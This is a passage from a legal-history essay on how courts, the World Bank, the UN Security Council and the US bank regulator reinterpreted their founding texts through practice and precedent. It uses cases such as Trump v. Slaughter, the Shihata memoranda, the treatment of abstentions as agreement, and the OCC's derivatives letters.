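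Practice that nobody opposed is harder to judge. Baude's test works best when opponents argue, lose and then stop arguing, because this shows they understood the question. If there was never an argument, perhaps everyone agreed, or perhaps nobody thought about it. A sensible rule would count silence as acceptance only from people who knew about the practice, had some way to object, and had a reason to. That rules out the families on the quay, who had a reason to object but didn't know about the practice, and the retrained welders, who knew about it but had every reason to keep quiet. Silence from the charity's regulator would mean the most, since its job is to object. If the trustees described the yard grants plainly in their annual report and the regulator read it and did nothing, that would be better evidence of acceptance than twenty unanimous votes by the trustees.

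Those votes are weak evidence because the trustees were judging their own powers. Blocher and Lemos (2016), in *Practice and Precedent in Historical Gloss Games*, describe gloss as a claim by one branch of government together with acquiescence by another. An organization that approves its own expansion supplies only the claim, even if it does so repeatedly. Practice that goes against the interpreter's own interest is much stronger evidence. If trustees had gone without fees for decades because they thought their charter prohibited fees, a later board that wanted to be paid would have to justify reading it differently.

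### What courts weigh before overruling

Even a reading that meets all these tests may be mistaken. American courts normally follow their past decisions, a policy called stare decisis, but the Supreme Court has never treated it as absolute. Justice Clarence Thomas would limit precedent much more. According to National Affairs' *Overrule Stare Decisis*, he thinks its only proper role is the liquidation of unclear texts.

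In Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization (2022), the Court overruled Roe v. Wade, the 1973 decision that recognized a constitutional right to abortion, and a 1992 decision that had kept Roe's core. The majority considered how serious the error was, how well the earlier judges had reasoned, whether courts could apply the rule consistently, whether it had distorted other areas of law, and whether people had relied on it in concrete ways. It took concrete reliance to mean mainly the kind found in matters like property and contracts, and it did not think a court could assess the broader claim that women had organized their lives around the right. The dissenters thought that this broader reliance was real even though it did not rest on contracts or property.

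Trustees could use the same list. Anyone who wants to overrule a decision already thinks it was wrong, so only the questions about workability and reliance might change their mind.

Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024) is closer to an organization's situation because it concerned how officials read the texts that give them power. Since 1984, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. An agency could adopt one reading, switch to another under the next president, and expect courts to accept both. The Court ended this practice and told judges to find the best reading themselves. Judges may still respect an agency's reading, particularly if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the statute and has kept to it since.

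The Court also let stand the earlier decisions that had upheld particular agency actions under the old method, unless a challenger has a better reason for overruling them than the method used to reach them. The port charity's trustees could likewise start with the charter each time instead of the nearest precedent, and let the past grants for dockers' licences and welders' machines stand. They would also need to stop citing those grants, or new applicants would bring the old method back.

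### Trump v. Slaughter

*Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) is the Supreme Court's most important recent decision on both practice and precedent. In March 2025 President Donald Trump fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), including Rebecca Slaughter, without alleging the inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance that the statute requires for removal. The Court had unanimously upheld this limit on removing FTC members in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). On 29 June 2026 it held, six to three, that the limit was unconstitutional, and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision.

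Apart from impeachment, the Constitution doesn't mention removing officials. Each side therefore relied on a long practice.

| | The president removes officials at will | Congress limits removal from some agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1789, with the first three departments | 1887, with the Interstate Commerce Commission |
| Side that gave up power | Congress, which passed the laws | Presidents, who signed the laws |
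| Main interruption | Laws after the Civil War that required the Senate's consent | President Franklin Roosevelt's firing of William Humphrey in 1933 |
| Court approval | Myers v. United States (1926) | Humphrey's Executor (1935) |

The majority used Madison's word and held that early practice had "liquidated" the question in the president's favour. It could point to opponents who had given up, such as Senator Daniel Webster, who disliked President Jackson's many firings but conceded in 1835 that the power was "settled by precedent". The dissenters replied that the House in 1789 had debated whether the president could remove officials without Congress's permission, not whether Congress could limit the power. Both sides accept that the first Congress settled something but disagree about what, which is the same difficulty Schwartz found with the bank.

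The dissenters also relied on the later practice, which had lasted 140 years with the support of more than a dozen presidents. The majority answered with INS v. Chadha (1983). In that case the Court struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive actions without passing a law, even though Congress had written it into nearly 300 provisions over fifty years. The majority wrote that no branch can gain power by "adverse possession", the rule that lets someone who openly occupies land for long enough become its owner. The dissenters pointed out that the legislative veto broke explicit rules about how Congress makes law, whereas no explicit rule covers removal.

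In both practices the side that lost power went along with it, which is about the best possible evidence of acceptance. By that measure the later practice is roughly as good as the earlier one, and Baude's theory, as Schwartz reads it, does not automatically prefer early practice to late. But the majority also thought that the Constitution's text and structure already gave the president this power, and so that the early practice confirmed the right answer and the later one departed from it. If so, practice did very little to settle the question. Law & Liberty's *The Constitution, Liquidation, and Originalism* raises the question of whether later decision-makers can reopen a provision that practice has settled. The majority seems to think they cannot, at least on removal.

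The majority found that every factor favored overruling the 1935 decision. That decision had called the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", labels that the majority thought disguised ordinary executive power. Later cases had undermined the decision, and lower courts disagreed about which agencies it covered.

The Court had created some of this trouble itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) recounts that courts at first applied the 1935 decision broadly. In 2010 and 2020 the Supreme Court declined to extend it to new kinds of agency, and in 2025 it let Trump fire members of other commissions through brief emergency orders. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting from a July 2025 order, called this "layering nothing on nothing" because the order rested on little except an earlier one with hardly any reasoning.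 She added that next time the majority would have two such orders to cite.

An old precedent can thus lose its force in much the same way that a charter's meaning drifts. This makes consistency and workability less neutral tests than they sound. A board that disliked one of its own rules could grant exceptions for two years and then drop the rule because nobody could tell when it applied.

*A President Unbound*, a critique of the decision, argues that the majority gave little if any weight to stare decisis. The majority did discuss reliance, but it held that Congress had no legitimate interest in keeping power that belonged to the president. This reasoning has some merit, for the same reason that trustees' votes to expand their own power count for little. But businesses and the public had relied on independent agencies too. And as the dissenters noted, stare decisis exists to protect some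 decisions that later judges think are wrong. Reliance could never protect such a decision if the error itself cancelled everyone's reliance on it.

The Court left room for one exception. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that on the same day, the Court ruled narrowly against Trump's removal of Lisa Cook from the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because the administration had not let her argue her case. In Slaughter, the majority suggested that the Federal Reserve may be special because it follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States. Madison's bank therefore still serves as a precedent, two centuries after people stopped agreeing about why it was constitutional.

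### The cost of starting again

Overruling a decision doesn't undo what people have already done in reliance on it. Within weeks of the 1935 ruling, the House amended the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board to give its members the same protection. Dozens of agencies now have similar protections.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority in Slaughter but wrote separately about its consequences. Congress gave these agencies broad powers to make rules and decide cases, perhaps because it believed that presidents would not control them. By correcting what it saw as an error, the Court left presidents in control of agencies that still have those powers, an arrangement that, on Gorsuch's account, nobody chose. Congress could take the powers back, but a president can veto the bill, so repeal may need two-thirds of both houses, though a simple majority was enough to grant them.

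A reset also treats similar people differently. If the port charity's trustees return to the strict meaning of "residents", a docker from the village who applied last year has a crane licence, while a neighbour who applies this year gets nothing. The trustees can leave old grants alone, as the Court did with old results in Loper Bright, but that doesn't help the neighbour. They could announce the change a year ahead, which would at least give people time to look for money elsewhere.

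Overturning precedent also leads to new mistakes, because a new reading of a charter will raise its own questions, and people will have to answer them without the experience that went into the old precedents. After Slaughter, as the dissenters pointed out, courts will have to decide how far the ruling reaches into the civil service, whether it covers bodies that mainly judge disputes, and how closely an agency must resemble the early national banks to keep its independence.

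The drift model from earlier gives a rough sense of when a reset is worthwhile. Suppose a fresh reading typically misses the baseline by 0.2 in either direction. If the current reading has drifted by only 0.1, a reset will usually make it worse. If it has drifted by 0.8, a reset will almost certainly help, though the reading will drift again if the push and the low weight on the text don't change.

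## How the World Bank and the United Nations reread their own charters

Neither the World Bank nor the United Nations has a supreme court that could order such a reset. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can advise them on what their charters mean, but in general only when they ask. Both charters are also hard to amend. To change the World Bank's charter, its Board of Governors must approve the amendment, and then 60% of the member countries, holding 85% of the votes, must accept it. The United States had about 17% of the votes in 1999, so it could block an amendment alone. To change the UN Charter, two-thirds of the members must ratify the amendment, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

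Officials who want to do something new therefore have a strong reason to look for permission in the existing text, and they work for the body that decides what that text permits. This makes both organizations more like the port charity than a court. One advantage they have over the charity is that the parties a broad reading might hurt are often member governments, which have lawyers, see most of the documents and can object.

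### A bank that had to ignore politics

Governments designed the World Bank in 1944, at a conference in Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to finance reconstruction and development. Article IV, section 10 of its charter, the Articles of Agreement, forbids the Bank and its officers to "interfere in the political affairs of any member" or to let a country's political character influence them. Under the same section, "only economic considerations shall be relevant to their decisions." The World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement* (2012) still contains the ban, under the heading "Political Activity Prohibited".

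The drafters expected the Bank to have a fairly modest role, mostly guaranteeing or joining in loans by private lenders, who would care about repayment and not ideology, and supporting specific projects that a technical committee had studied. An early American draft applied the ban on political considerations only to loan applications, but a committee at Bretton Woods extended it to all the Bank's decisions. In a February 1944 paper, the US Treasury conceded that no set of rules could keep politics out completely and that much would depend on the character of the people in charge.

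The Bank's Executive Directors, who represent the member countries and vote on loans, can also interpret the Articles, though any member can ask the Board of Governors to review their reading. In practice the directors rely on the Bank's chief lawyer, the General Counsel. Ibrahim Shihata, who took that office in 1983 and held it for over fifteen years, described the routine in a lecture, *The Creative Role of the Lawyer* (Shihata, 1999). He reported that the directors had made only one formal interpretation since July 1964, on a technical question about the gold dollar. Otherwise the General Counsel wrote an opinion, the directors endorsed it or went along with it, and it became part of the Bank's practice. According to Shihata, the directors had never disagreed with an opinion's conclusions since at least 1983.

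The argument that stretched the ban most predates Shihata's opinions. Hassane Cissé, then the Bank's deputy general counsel, traces it in a chapter of *International Financial Institutions and Global Legal Governance*, edited by Cissé, Bradlow and Kingsbury (2012). In the late 1940s the Bank refused Poland a loan, although the economic case looked good, because the American director had said he would vote against it. The Bank explained in its annual report that political tensions directly affect a country's economy and credit. By this reasoning, it could consider political facts as long as they had economic effects.

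In the 1960s the Bank used the same distinction to resist pressure from the UN General Assembly, which asked it to stop lending to Portugal, because of its colonies, and to South Africa, because of apartheid. The Bank's lawyers replied that these policies were part of the two countries' "political character", which the Bank could consider only for its economic effects. The Bank later stopped lending to both countries, but gave other reasons.

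### Structural adjustment and three memoranda

Under the Articles, the Bank lends for specific projects "except in special circumstances". In 1980, with many borrowers running out of foreign currency, it introduced structural adjustment loans, which helped a country cover its foreign payments while its government changed economic policy. At first, the conditions concerned the economy as a whole. By the end of the decade, under some agreements, the Bank released money only if the government cut the number of civil servants, reorganized ministries, or closed, restructured or offered to sell state companies.

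Shihata's department reconciled this lending with the charter in a series of memoranda. One from December 1984, on project and non-project financing, explained what "specific projects" and "special circumstances" meant. Another from December 1987, on the political ban, confirmed that the Bank could consider political instability that threatened a borrower's economy, and added that nobody had a legal remedy against a director whose vote had unstated political motives.

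The third memorandum, of May 1988, placed adjustment loans under the "special circumstances" exception. These loans could cover a serious gap in a country's balance of payments or the costs of a reform. Each loan had to meet such a financial need, so the Bank still could not pay a government simply to adopt the policies the Bank thought best for it.

The 1984 and 1988 memoranda came four and eight years after the first of these loans, when the Bank had already committed itself to such lending. Finding the loans unlawful would have been awkward, since they made up about 18% of lending by the Bank's main arm over the decade. Even so, the lawyers may well have been right about "special circumstances", which is a loose phrase.

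### The governance memorandum of 1990

In November 1989 a World Bank study blamed many of sub-Saharan Africa's troubles on a "crisis of governance", and called for independent courts, a free press and respect for human rights. Some of the Bank's staff then wanted to tackle governance "head-on", while others thought the Bank's credibility depended on keeping out of politics.

Shihata answered them in a 57-page memorandum dated 30 November 1990, though he later cited it by the date 21 December. The copy in the World Bank's *PRDDR* (1991), an archive folder on governance, cites all three earlier memoranda. In it, Shihata writes that the Bank's interest in governance appears to be "a logical last step" in its growing involvement in policy reform.

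The argument depends on how "political" and "governance" are defined. "Political" can cover everything a government does, including economic policy, but the Articles treat economics and politics as separate. Shihata therefore chose a narrower dictionary sense, in which "political" refers to taking sides, to parties and to political convictions. Managing a country's money and resources efficiently still counted as economic, even where people fought over it. "Governance" also had a broad sense, the exercise of political power, and a narrower one, which Shihata called "good order", meaning rules that people know in advance, that officials actually apply, and that working institutions enforce. Economic reform fails without good order, so the Bank could treat it as an economic consideration.

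This let the Bank support, and attach loan conditions about, reform of the civil service, the law, public accounts and budgeting. It could help a government reduce corruption among its officials. Shihata still refused a good deal:

- preferring one form of government to another, or making Western-style democracy a condition of loans
- favouring a party or candidate
- carrying political messages to borrowers on behalf of donor governments
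- choosing a country's budget priorities for it
- acting on a political event unless its economic effects were direct, obvious and "preponderant"

A Bank evaluation report had recently suggested that staff stay in low-key contact with all the parties competing for power. Shihata warned that talking to opposition parties could easily look like interference.

The memorandum contains two positions on amendment that are slightly in tension. Shihata insisted that the directors could not interpret a ban on political activities as permission for them, and that anyone who wanted the Bank to promote political reform would have to amend the Articles. But Shihata also suggested that a well-drawn line between permitted and prohibited activities might make amendment unnecessary for the members who cared most about governance, because interpretation would be enough for anything on the permitted side.

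In the following weeks, Bank staff wrote a note in which they used the memorandum as a framework and looked for work in a "gray area" where the Bank had so far done little. They thought that paying more systematic attention to open public accounts might eventually lead the Bank into subjects that had been closed to it, such as military spending. The Bank's lawyers resisted this, and in December 1991 Shihata told the directors that the Bank should not decide how much a country ought to spend on its military. Cissé reports that two decades later the Bank still did not finance military expenditure.

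### Corruption, human rights and the police

On 22 June 1995 several directors remarked that Bank documents increasingly passed political judgment on borrowing countries, and asked what the "appropriate boundaries" were. Shihata replied with a legal opinion, later published as *Prohibition of Political Activities in the Bank's Work* (2003). It presumably kept to the 1990 position, because Shihata said in 1999 that the General Counsel had always held that all the Bank's organs must obey the ban on political activity until the members amended it. On this view, economic considerations remained relevant even when they had political origins, but partisan politics remained prohibited.

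The lawyers could also refuse on smaller matters. According to an internal World Bank file, in December 1995 staff wanted the Bank to finance severance pay for workers at state enterprises on terms that went further than the lawyers would accept, and they considered taking the question to the Executive Directors.

James Wolfensohn, who became the Bank's president that year, recalled in 2004 that the General Counsel had warned him within days of his arrival not to mention "the 'C' word", meaning corruption (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2013). His account is odd because the 1990 memorandum mentions corruption openly and allows the Bank to help reduce it in a civil service. Perhaps the word was riskier in a president's speech than in a legal opinion.

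In 1996 Wolfensohn publicly promised to deal with "the cancer of corruption". Shihata then explained that the Bank could help fight corruption because it already had experience with governance questions that affected development, and because corruption had become a major issue of development policy. This was an argument from precedent. Cissé notes that the change caused little controversy because the Bank was already working on governance. Shihata still ruled out the Bank acting as a "world government". When the Bank later helped countries recover money that corrupt officials had hidden abroad, its guidelines kept staff out of particular law enforcement cases.

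The Bank took longer to change its position on human rights. It had long paid for schools and clinics, which serve social and economic rights, but in 1990 Shihata held that a government's respect for civil and political rights could not in itself decide whether it got a loan. The Bank could consider abuses if they had significant direct economic effects, or if the UN Security Council imposed binding obligations. Keeping to the ban could look very bad, as it did in 1994, when the Bank issued a report on development in Rwanda while the genocide was under way. The report noted the massacres and then gave its recommendations.

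In January 2006 the General Counsel, Roberto Dañino, concluded in an opinion that the Articles permitted the Bank to recognize the human rights side of its work, and sometimes required it to. He also argued in a World Bank magazine that human rights were becoming a legitimate part of that work. The directors never adopted the opinion, but Dañino's successor, Ana Palacio, called it a "clear evolution" from the earlier restrictive reading. She said that it updated the legal position "to accord with the Bank's practice" and with current international law. The Bank's practice had therefore changed first, and its lawyers changed their reading to match. Palacio stressed that the opinion allowed action without demanding it. The Bank did not adopt a general human rights policy, and it still refused to organize or monitor elections.

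The Bank took up criminal justice last, having stayed out of it because prosecuting and imprisoning people is an exercise of sovereign power. In Afghanistan, after a 2002 legal note, a trust fund that the Bank administered passed donors' money to a UN agency for police salaries, uniforms and vehicles. The Bank only handled the payments and did not supervise the work. In early 2012, the Bank's lawyers issued a general note on which criminal justice work fell within its mandate. While the Bank was still developing this approach, Cissé explained that it could support selected work if the work had an "appropriate and objective economic rationale" and if staff assessed and reduced the risk of political interference. Cissé said that buying weapons and working on individual cases raised serious legal problems, and described police, prosecutors and prisons as "gray areas".

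That test seems looser than the one in the 1990 memorandum, which required the economic effects of a political matter to be direct, obvious and preponderant. The port charity's stated reason lost its qualifying words in much the same way. Critics of the 2012 note say it satisfies neither half of the ban, which allows only economic considerations and forbids interference. They suspect its main purpose was to keep groups with different interests believing they agreed on what the Bank's mandate meant.

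### Purpose against original meaning

Shihata defended reading the Articles in light of their purpose. He argued that the members had created the Bank to finance productive investment in a changing world, that they could rarely amend its charter, and that a Bank that kept to the concerns of the 1940s would soon have been irrelevant. But he held that a purposive reading still had to fit the ordinary meaning of the words and could not replace amendment. He also gave a practical reason for caution in an exchange with Handl, an academic critic. He pointed out that auditors and the underwriters of the Bank's bonds rely on its lawyers' opinions, and asked how much credibility those lawyers would keep if they defined a prohibition as a permission.

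This is a better safeguard than most charities have, but it has a weakness. Shihata said in the lecture that an opinion had to be legally correct and also help the directors do the Bank's business, and the General Counsel reported to the Bank's president. An adviser in that position can firmly refuse a few things, but would find it much harder to tell the Bank that a large and growing part of its lending had been a mistake.

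Others start from what the ban meant when governments adopted it. In *(Why) Was the World Bank Supposed to Be a Nonpolitical Organization* (2014), the legal scholar Ronald Janse looks back to the years 1941 to 1948 to interpret the clause's original meaning and rationale. By that standard, a new activity is political if an informed reader in the 1940s would have called it political, regardless of the Bank's later needs.

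The drafting history partly supports both sides. Harry Dexter White, the American official behind the first drafts, wanted the Bank to "scrupulously avoid" interfering in members' political affairs, and the British economist John Maynard Keynes added a demand for strict impartiality. They knew that economics and politics mix, and seem to have worried mainly about favouritism between ideologies and blocs. Helping a government audit its accounts conflicts with neither concern, whatever its ideology. Nobody at Bretton Woods expected the Bank to do this, but that shows only how they expected the charter to be applied, not what it means.

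Loan conditions are harder to defend. The ban covers both political motives and interference in a country's political affairs. If a government must dismiss a third of its civil servants to receive a loan, the Bank's motive may be purely economic, but the condition may still interfere in the country's politics. Shihata argued that help with civil service reform cannot be unauthorized interference if the country requests it. That argument works when the government is free to refuse. A government that cannot pay for its imports has little freedom to refuse, and by 1990 many of the Bank's borrowers had been in that position.

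Cissé generally favours keeping the ban and interpreting it flexibly, but also objects that changing the charter by interpretation deprives small countries of a protection they had when they joined. An amendment needs 85% of the votes, while a simple majority of the directors can endorse a new reading. The international lawyer Bhupinder Chimni goes further, arguing that the Bank classifies powerful members' non-economic interests as "economic" and has moved the line between the two to suit the countries with the most votes.

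### How an abstention came to count as agreement

The best-known rereading at the United Nations is of a phrase in Article 27(3) of the UN Charter. The article originally required seven votes for a Security Council decision on anything other than procedure, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The permanent members are China, France, Britain, the United States and Russia, which took over the Soviet Union's seat. The phrase most obviously means that all five must vote yes, but the Council often acts when one of them abstains.

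Arsanjani's report for the Institute of International Law, *Are there Limits to the Dynamic Interpretation of the Constitution and Statutes*, follows the change case by case. On 1 August 1947 the Council called for an end to fighting between Dutch and Indonesian forces. Britain and France abstained. France doubted the Council's authority in the matter but did not want to obstruct it. At a meeting that month, when the Council was less than two years old, its president, a Syrian diplomat, declared that an abstention was not a veto and that members had accepted this interpretation "for a long time".

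In January 1948, Argentina objected after a permanent member abstained on a resolution about India and Pakistan. Its representative argued that if the great powers wished to give up their privilege, they should do so publicly, because abstaining let them allow a good decision to pass without setting a precedent by supporting it. The British representative replied that every written constitution develops through the practice of its institutions. In March 1949, Argentina and Egypt argued that the Council's recommendation to admit Israel was invalid because one permanent member had abstained. The Council's Cuban president relied on past practice and declared the resolution adopted, and the Soviet representative agreed. A few days later, after another abstention, Egypt asked whether the Council could change the Charter by "jurisprudence" instead of amendment.

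By 1954 the Security Council had adopted 64 non-procedural decisions with at least one permanent member abstaining. When the members enlarged the Council in 1965, they amended Article 27 but kept the words "concurring votes", knowing that the Council did not treat an abstention as a veto. This is about as strong as evidence of tacit acceptance gets.

In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, which South Africa was occupying in defiance of the Security Council, the ICJ considered the Council's practice of not counting a permanent member's abstention as a veto. South Africa argued that the resolution requesting the opinion was invalid because permanent members had abstained. The Court looked at years of rulings by the Council's presidents and the positions of its members, especially the permanent ones, and found that the practice was "generally accepted by Members of the United Nations". In 1991 the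 UN Secretariat noted that many writers called the practice a "de facto modification" of the Charter.

In November 1990 the Security Council authorized states to use "all necessary means" to get Iraq out of Kuwait. China abstained, and no government questioned whether the vote was lawful.

This rereading compares well with the Bank's. The permanent members gave up a little of their power to block decisions rather than enlarging their authority, and the countries that disliked the new reading argued against it in open meetings. Argentina still had a point, because the permanent members were not acting purely against their own interest. Abstaining lets a great power allow a decision it wants to pass without having to answer for it.

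The precedent for the Security Council acting while a permanent member is absent is less satisfactory. The Soviet Union stayed away from some meetings on Iran in 1946, and again from January to August 1950 in protest at who held China's seat. During the second boycott, the Council condemned North Korea's invasion of the South and recommended that members help repel it. The Soviet Union objected that a Council acting without two of its lawful permanent members was not the Security Council. The other members ignored the objection. They did not persuade the Soviet Union, but their position prevailed because no permanent member has stayed away since.

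The General Assembly's treatment of colonies looks more like the Bank's history. Article 73(e) required governments with colonies to send the UN technical information about economic, social and educational conditions there, but it gave no organ the job of checking the information. By 1947 the Assembly had set up a committee to examine the reports, and in the mid-1950s it started asking for political information as well. In 1960 it declared that colonial peoples had a right to independence and decided which Spanish and Portuguese territories the article covered. The Assembly had turned a duty to send information into a programme for ending colonial rule. Few people today would want that undone, so calling the change "drift" need not imply criticism.

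### Practice, agreement and who enforces the limits

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter must also consider "subsequent practice" in applying the treaty, if that practice establishes the parties' agreement on its meaning. This test is less demanding than Madison's liquidation because it does not require debate over the text, but a repeated practice does not meet it unless it establishes that agreement.

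Abstention on the Security Council passes this test fairly easily. The Bank's practice is more doubtful, since the parties to its charter are its member countries and much of the practice comes from staff, lawyers and a majority of directors. The evidence is sometimes a single word, as when one Bank policy on conflict warns staff against interfering in a member's "domestic affairs", where the Articles have "political affairs". Cissé suggests that the directors' endorsement of this wording might count as a later interpretation of the Articles, but a government could easily have approved the policy without thinking it was settling what the Articles meant.

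Arsanjani found that the limits on such rereadings have little practical force. The delegates who drafted the UN Charter in San Francisco chose not to give any organ final authority to interpret it, so each organ interprets the Charter in the course of its own work. The Vienna rules on treaty interpretation are flexible, and an aggrieved member usually has nowhere to appeal. However, Arsanjani thinks organizations have been more careful with provisions that expressly limit their powers. Organizations also depend on their members' cooperation, and an organization that read its charter outrageously might fall apart.

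In September 2021 the Institute of International Law adopted a resolution based on this work. The resolution, *Limits to Evolutive Interpretation of the Constituent Instruments of the Organizations* (2021), accepts that UN bodies may reread their charters to meet new problems and fill unforeseen gaps. A new reading must be consistent with the charter, particularly its object and purpose. It must also take account of the fundamental principles of international law and of what other organizations do, and it may not violate the few rules that no treaty can override, which include basic human rights. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a reading that the members generally agree on "should be presumed to be valid".

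None of these clauses names anyone to enforce them. The presumption also gives great weight to general agreement among the members. That is fine for abstention but would help less in a dispute like the one over the Bank's loan conditions, where borrowers and lenders may disagree. Still, the Bank's history suggests that Arsanjani's conclusion is slightly too bleak. For decades the Bank refused to run elections or fund armies, even though no court made it refuse. Its lawyers' reputation, its need to borrow from investors and its members' objections seem to have provided some of the restraint that a court might have.

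The legal scholar Julian Arato asks how much has changed, regardless of who approved the change. In *A Theory of Informal Constitutional Change in International Organizations*, Arato (2013) distinguishes an organization's formal constitution, the treaty text, from its material constitution, the full set of rules that actually govern how it makes and applies its decisions. Arato uses the term "transformation" for a change to the material constitution that leaves the text intact. Such a change can go as far as an amendment.

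Legal analysis alone makes it hard to see that a charter has been transformed, because when an interpreter has the final say, its reading officially becomes what the charter meant all along. Arato therefore also looks at who makes the rules, who can block them, and how much power the organization has over its member governments. By that measure, the abstention rule is a modest change, because any permanent member can still block a resolution by voting against it. The Bank's rereading moved some influence over ministries and budgets from borrowing governments to the Bank, though the text of Article IV, section 10 stayed the same.

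Arato's main example is a larger change than either of these. For about fifty years the Security Council dealt with particular conflicts. Since then it has also claimed the power to make general rules for every country, for instance on terrorism and nuclear proliferation. It bases this claim on its original duty to maintain international peace and security. Arato thinks this changed the UN as much as any formal amendment, and accepts that there may be good reasons to limit informal change to smaller matters. A new way of counting votes would fit within that limit much more easily than a power to make rules for every country.

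## How numbered legal opinions widened bank powers and presidential war powers

The World Bank's General Counsel wrote a major memorandum every few years. Two US government offices also interpret their founding texts, and they file their written opinions so that later lawyers can cite them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had numbered its interpretive letters up to 1188 by December 2025. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has fewer opinions on when a president may use force without asking Congress.

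The Constitution is a charter. The National Bank Act is less obviously one, but *Federal Corporate Law and the Business of Banking* (Menand and Ricks, 2021) treats it as a corporation law whose powers clause is part of every national bank's corporate charter.

### What counts as banking

The clause dates from the Civil War. It gives a national bank the incidental powers it needs "to carry on the business of banking" and lists five activities: trading promissory notes and similar debts, taking deposits, dealing in exchange, coin and bullion, making loans, and issuing banknotes. In a 1995 case about annuities, the Supreme Court held that the list was not complete and that the OCC could decide, "within reasonable bounds", what else was banking.

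A bank can therefore justify a new activity in two ways. The activity can be part of the business of banking. To decide this, the OCC asks whether the activity is functionally equivalent to a traditional banking activity or a logical outgrowth of one, whether it helps the bank or its customers, and whether banks already take similar risks. Or the activity can be incidental, meaning "convenient" or "useful" to an activity that is banking. The distinction matters because once an activity counts as banking, a bank may also do whatever is useful to that activity.

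### From silver coins to old cardboard

The early rulings were modest. According to a letter the OCC (2000) sent to Congress, later numbered 892, the agency decided in 1974 that banks could sell silver forward to protect against a fall in its price, because they had the power to deal in coins. In 1976 it let them use futures to guard against changes in interest rates on their loans. Both rulings allowed hedges, positions that offset a risk the bank already has, and the risks came from business on the list of bank powers.

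In July 1987, in No-Objection Letter 87-5, the OCC let a bank trade swaps on oil prices. A swap is a derivative, a contract whose payments depend on the price of something else. For example, a power producer might pay a bank the market price of electricity and receive a fixed price in return, which protects it if prices fall. In the 1987 case, the bank matched every swap with an exactly opposite swap, so its only risk was that one of the other parties might not pay. The OCC called this financial intermediation, which is also what a bank does when it takes deposits and lends them out.

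The OCC then loosened the safeguards one at a time. In 1990 it allowed swaps without an exact match. In 1993 it let a bank take delivery of commodities as a hedge. In 1994 it approved swaps on share prices, reasoning that swaps are in some respects "direct descendants" of deposit contracts, since in both the bank takes in money and pays a return. The table continues the series with Letter 892 and the OCC's *Interpretive Letter #937* (2002), *Interpretive Letter #1039* (2005) and *Interpretive Letter #1040* (2005).

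| Letter | New activity | Main earlier letters | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 892, September 2000 | Owning company shares to hedge derivatives on share prices | 652 (share swaps), 632 and 684 (holding commodities) | Shares are the cheapest and most accurate hedge, so owning them is incidental to banking |
| 937, June 2002 | Cash-settled derivatives on electricity | 87-5, 90-1, 892 | Functionally equivalent to derivatives on oil and gas |
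| 1039, 13 September 2005 | Matched, cash-settled derivatives on more than fifty commodities and related indices | 87-5, 937 | Only the commodity changes, not the activity |
| 1040, 15 September 2005 | Trading pollution permits themselves, to settle and hedge derivatives | 1039, 892 | Permits are entries in a database, with none of the storage risks of oil |

Letter 892 depended on a change in how the OCC classified swaps. In 1994 the OCC had treated them as incidental to deposits and loans. By 2000 it treated them as part of the business of banking, so things useful to swaps, such as shares, could now be incidental to that business. To support this change, the OCC cited an unpublished letter that one of its lawyers had sent to a lawyer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in October 1998. The OCC dates that letter 29 October in Letter 892 but 20 October in Letter 937.

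The OCC also had to interpret a sentence that Congress added in 1933, saying that nothing in the clause "shall authorize" a bank to buy shares for its own account. The OCC read this as a limit on the permission to buy certain bonds, which Congress granted at the same time, and not as a general ban. The drafting history supports this reading fairly well, because Congress kept revising the two provisions to match. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found the reading reasonable in *Equity Hedging* (2001).

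Letter 1039 is harder to defend. In 2002 the OCC had told one bank that adding electricity would change only the commodity and not the nature of its business. Three years later, in Letter 1039, the OCC cited the 2002 letter as having "already determined" that banks could use any commodity that met this description. This turned a finding about electricity into a general rule, and the new list included crude oil, cattle, orange juice and old newspapers. The port charity's trustees made a similar change when they wrote "livelihoods" and left out the port.

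Two days later, in Letter 1040, the OCC answered what seems to have been the same bank's next request, this time about pollution permits. Letter 1039 had been an easy decision partly because the bank would match its trades and settle them in cash. The OCC now waived both conditions, and it cited its approval of share ownership to explain why it didn't need to keep the bank's holdings small.

The list kept growing. The OCC's *Interpretive Letter #1059* (2006) concerned polypropylene and a grade of old corrugated cardboard. *Interpretive Letter #1089* (2007) allowed derivatives on property indices, and another bank proposed swaps on natural catastrophes. When a bank wanted farmers' loan repayments to vary with crop prices, the OCC found that various precedents of its own "collectively" permitted this.

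### Did banking change, or only the reading?

The law professor Omarova (2009), in *The Quiet Metamorphosis*, examined the OCC's derivatives letters from the mid-1980s to the end of 2008. According to the abstract in Legal History Blog's *Omarova on How Derivatives Changed the 'Business of Banking'* (2009), the OCC gradually came to define the business of banking as all financial intermediation and dealing in every form of financial risk. Omarova thinks this let large banks turn from cautious deposit-takers into wholesale dealers in risk. The flexible reading may also have kept an obsolete statute in force by reducing the pressure on Congress to replace it. Scalia made a similar complaint about constitutional amendments.

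In its defence, the OCC argues that banking itself changes and that commodity derivatives are a modern form of what banks have always done. This is a fair point, since banks have not used one of the five listed powers, issuing banknotes, since 1935. Congress also seemed to approve. In 1999 it exempted many bank swaps from registration under a securities law. The accompanying report called the exempt products activities "in which banks have traditionally engaged", although commodity swaps were then only twelve years old.

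The defence works better for each letter than for the series. Calling two contracts "functionally equivalent" mostly compares their form, and a swap on cardboard has the same form as a swap on oil. The OCC worried about the differences in risk but left them to each bank's examiner, who had to approve the bank's controls before trading started. That approval might keep a bank solvent, but it would not measure how far the meaning of "banking" had moved. In May 2000 a federal appeals court held that this clause did not let national banks sell crop insurance, and warned that the "logical outgrowth" argument needed limits. But the court accepted functional equivalence, the argument the OCC used for electricity two years later.

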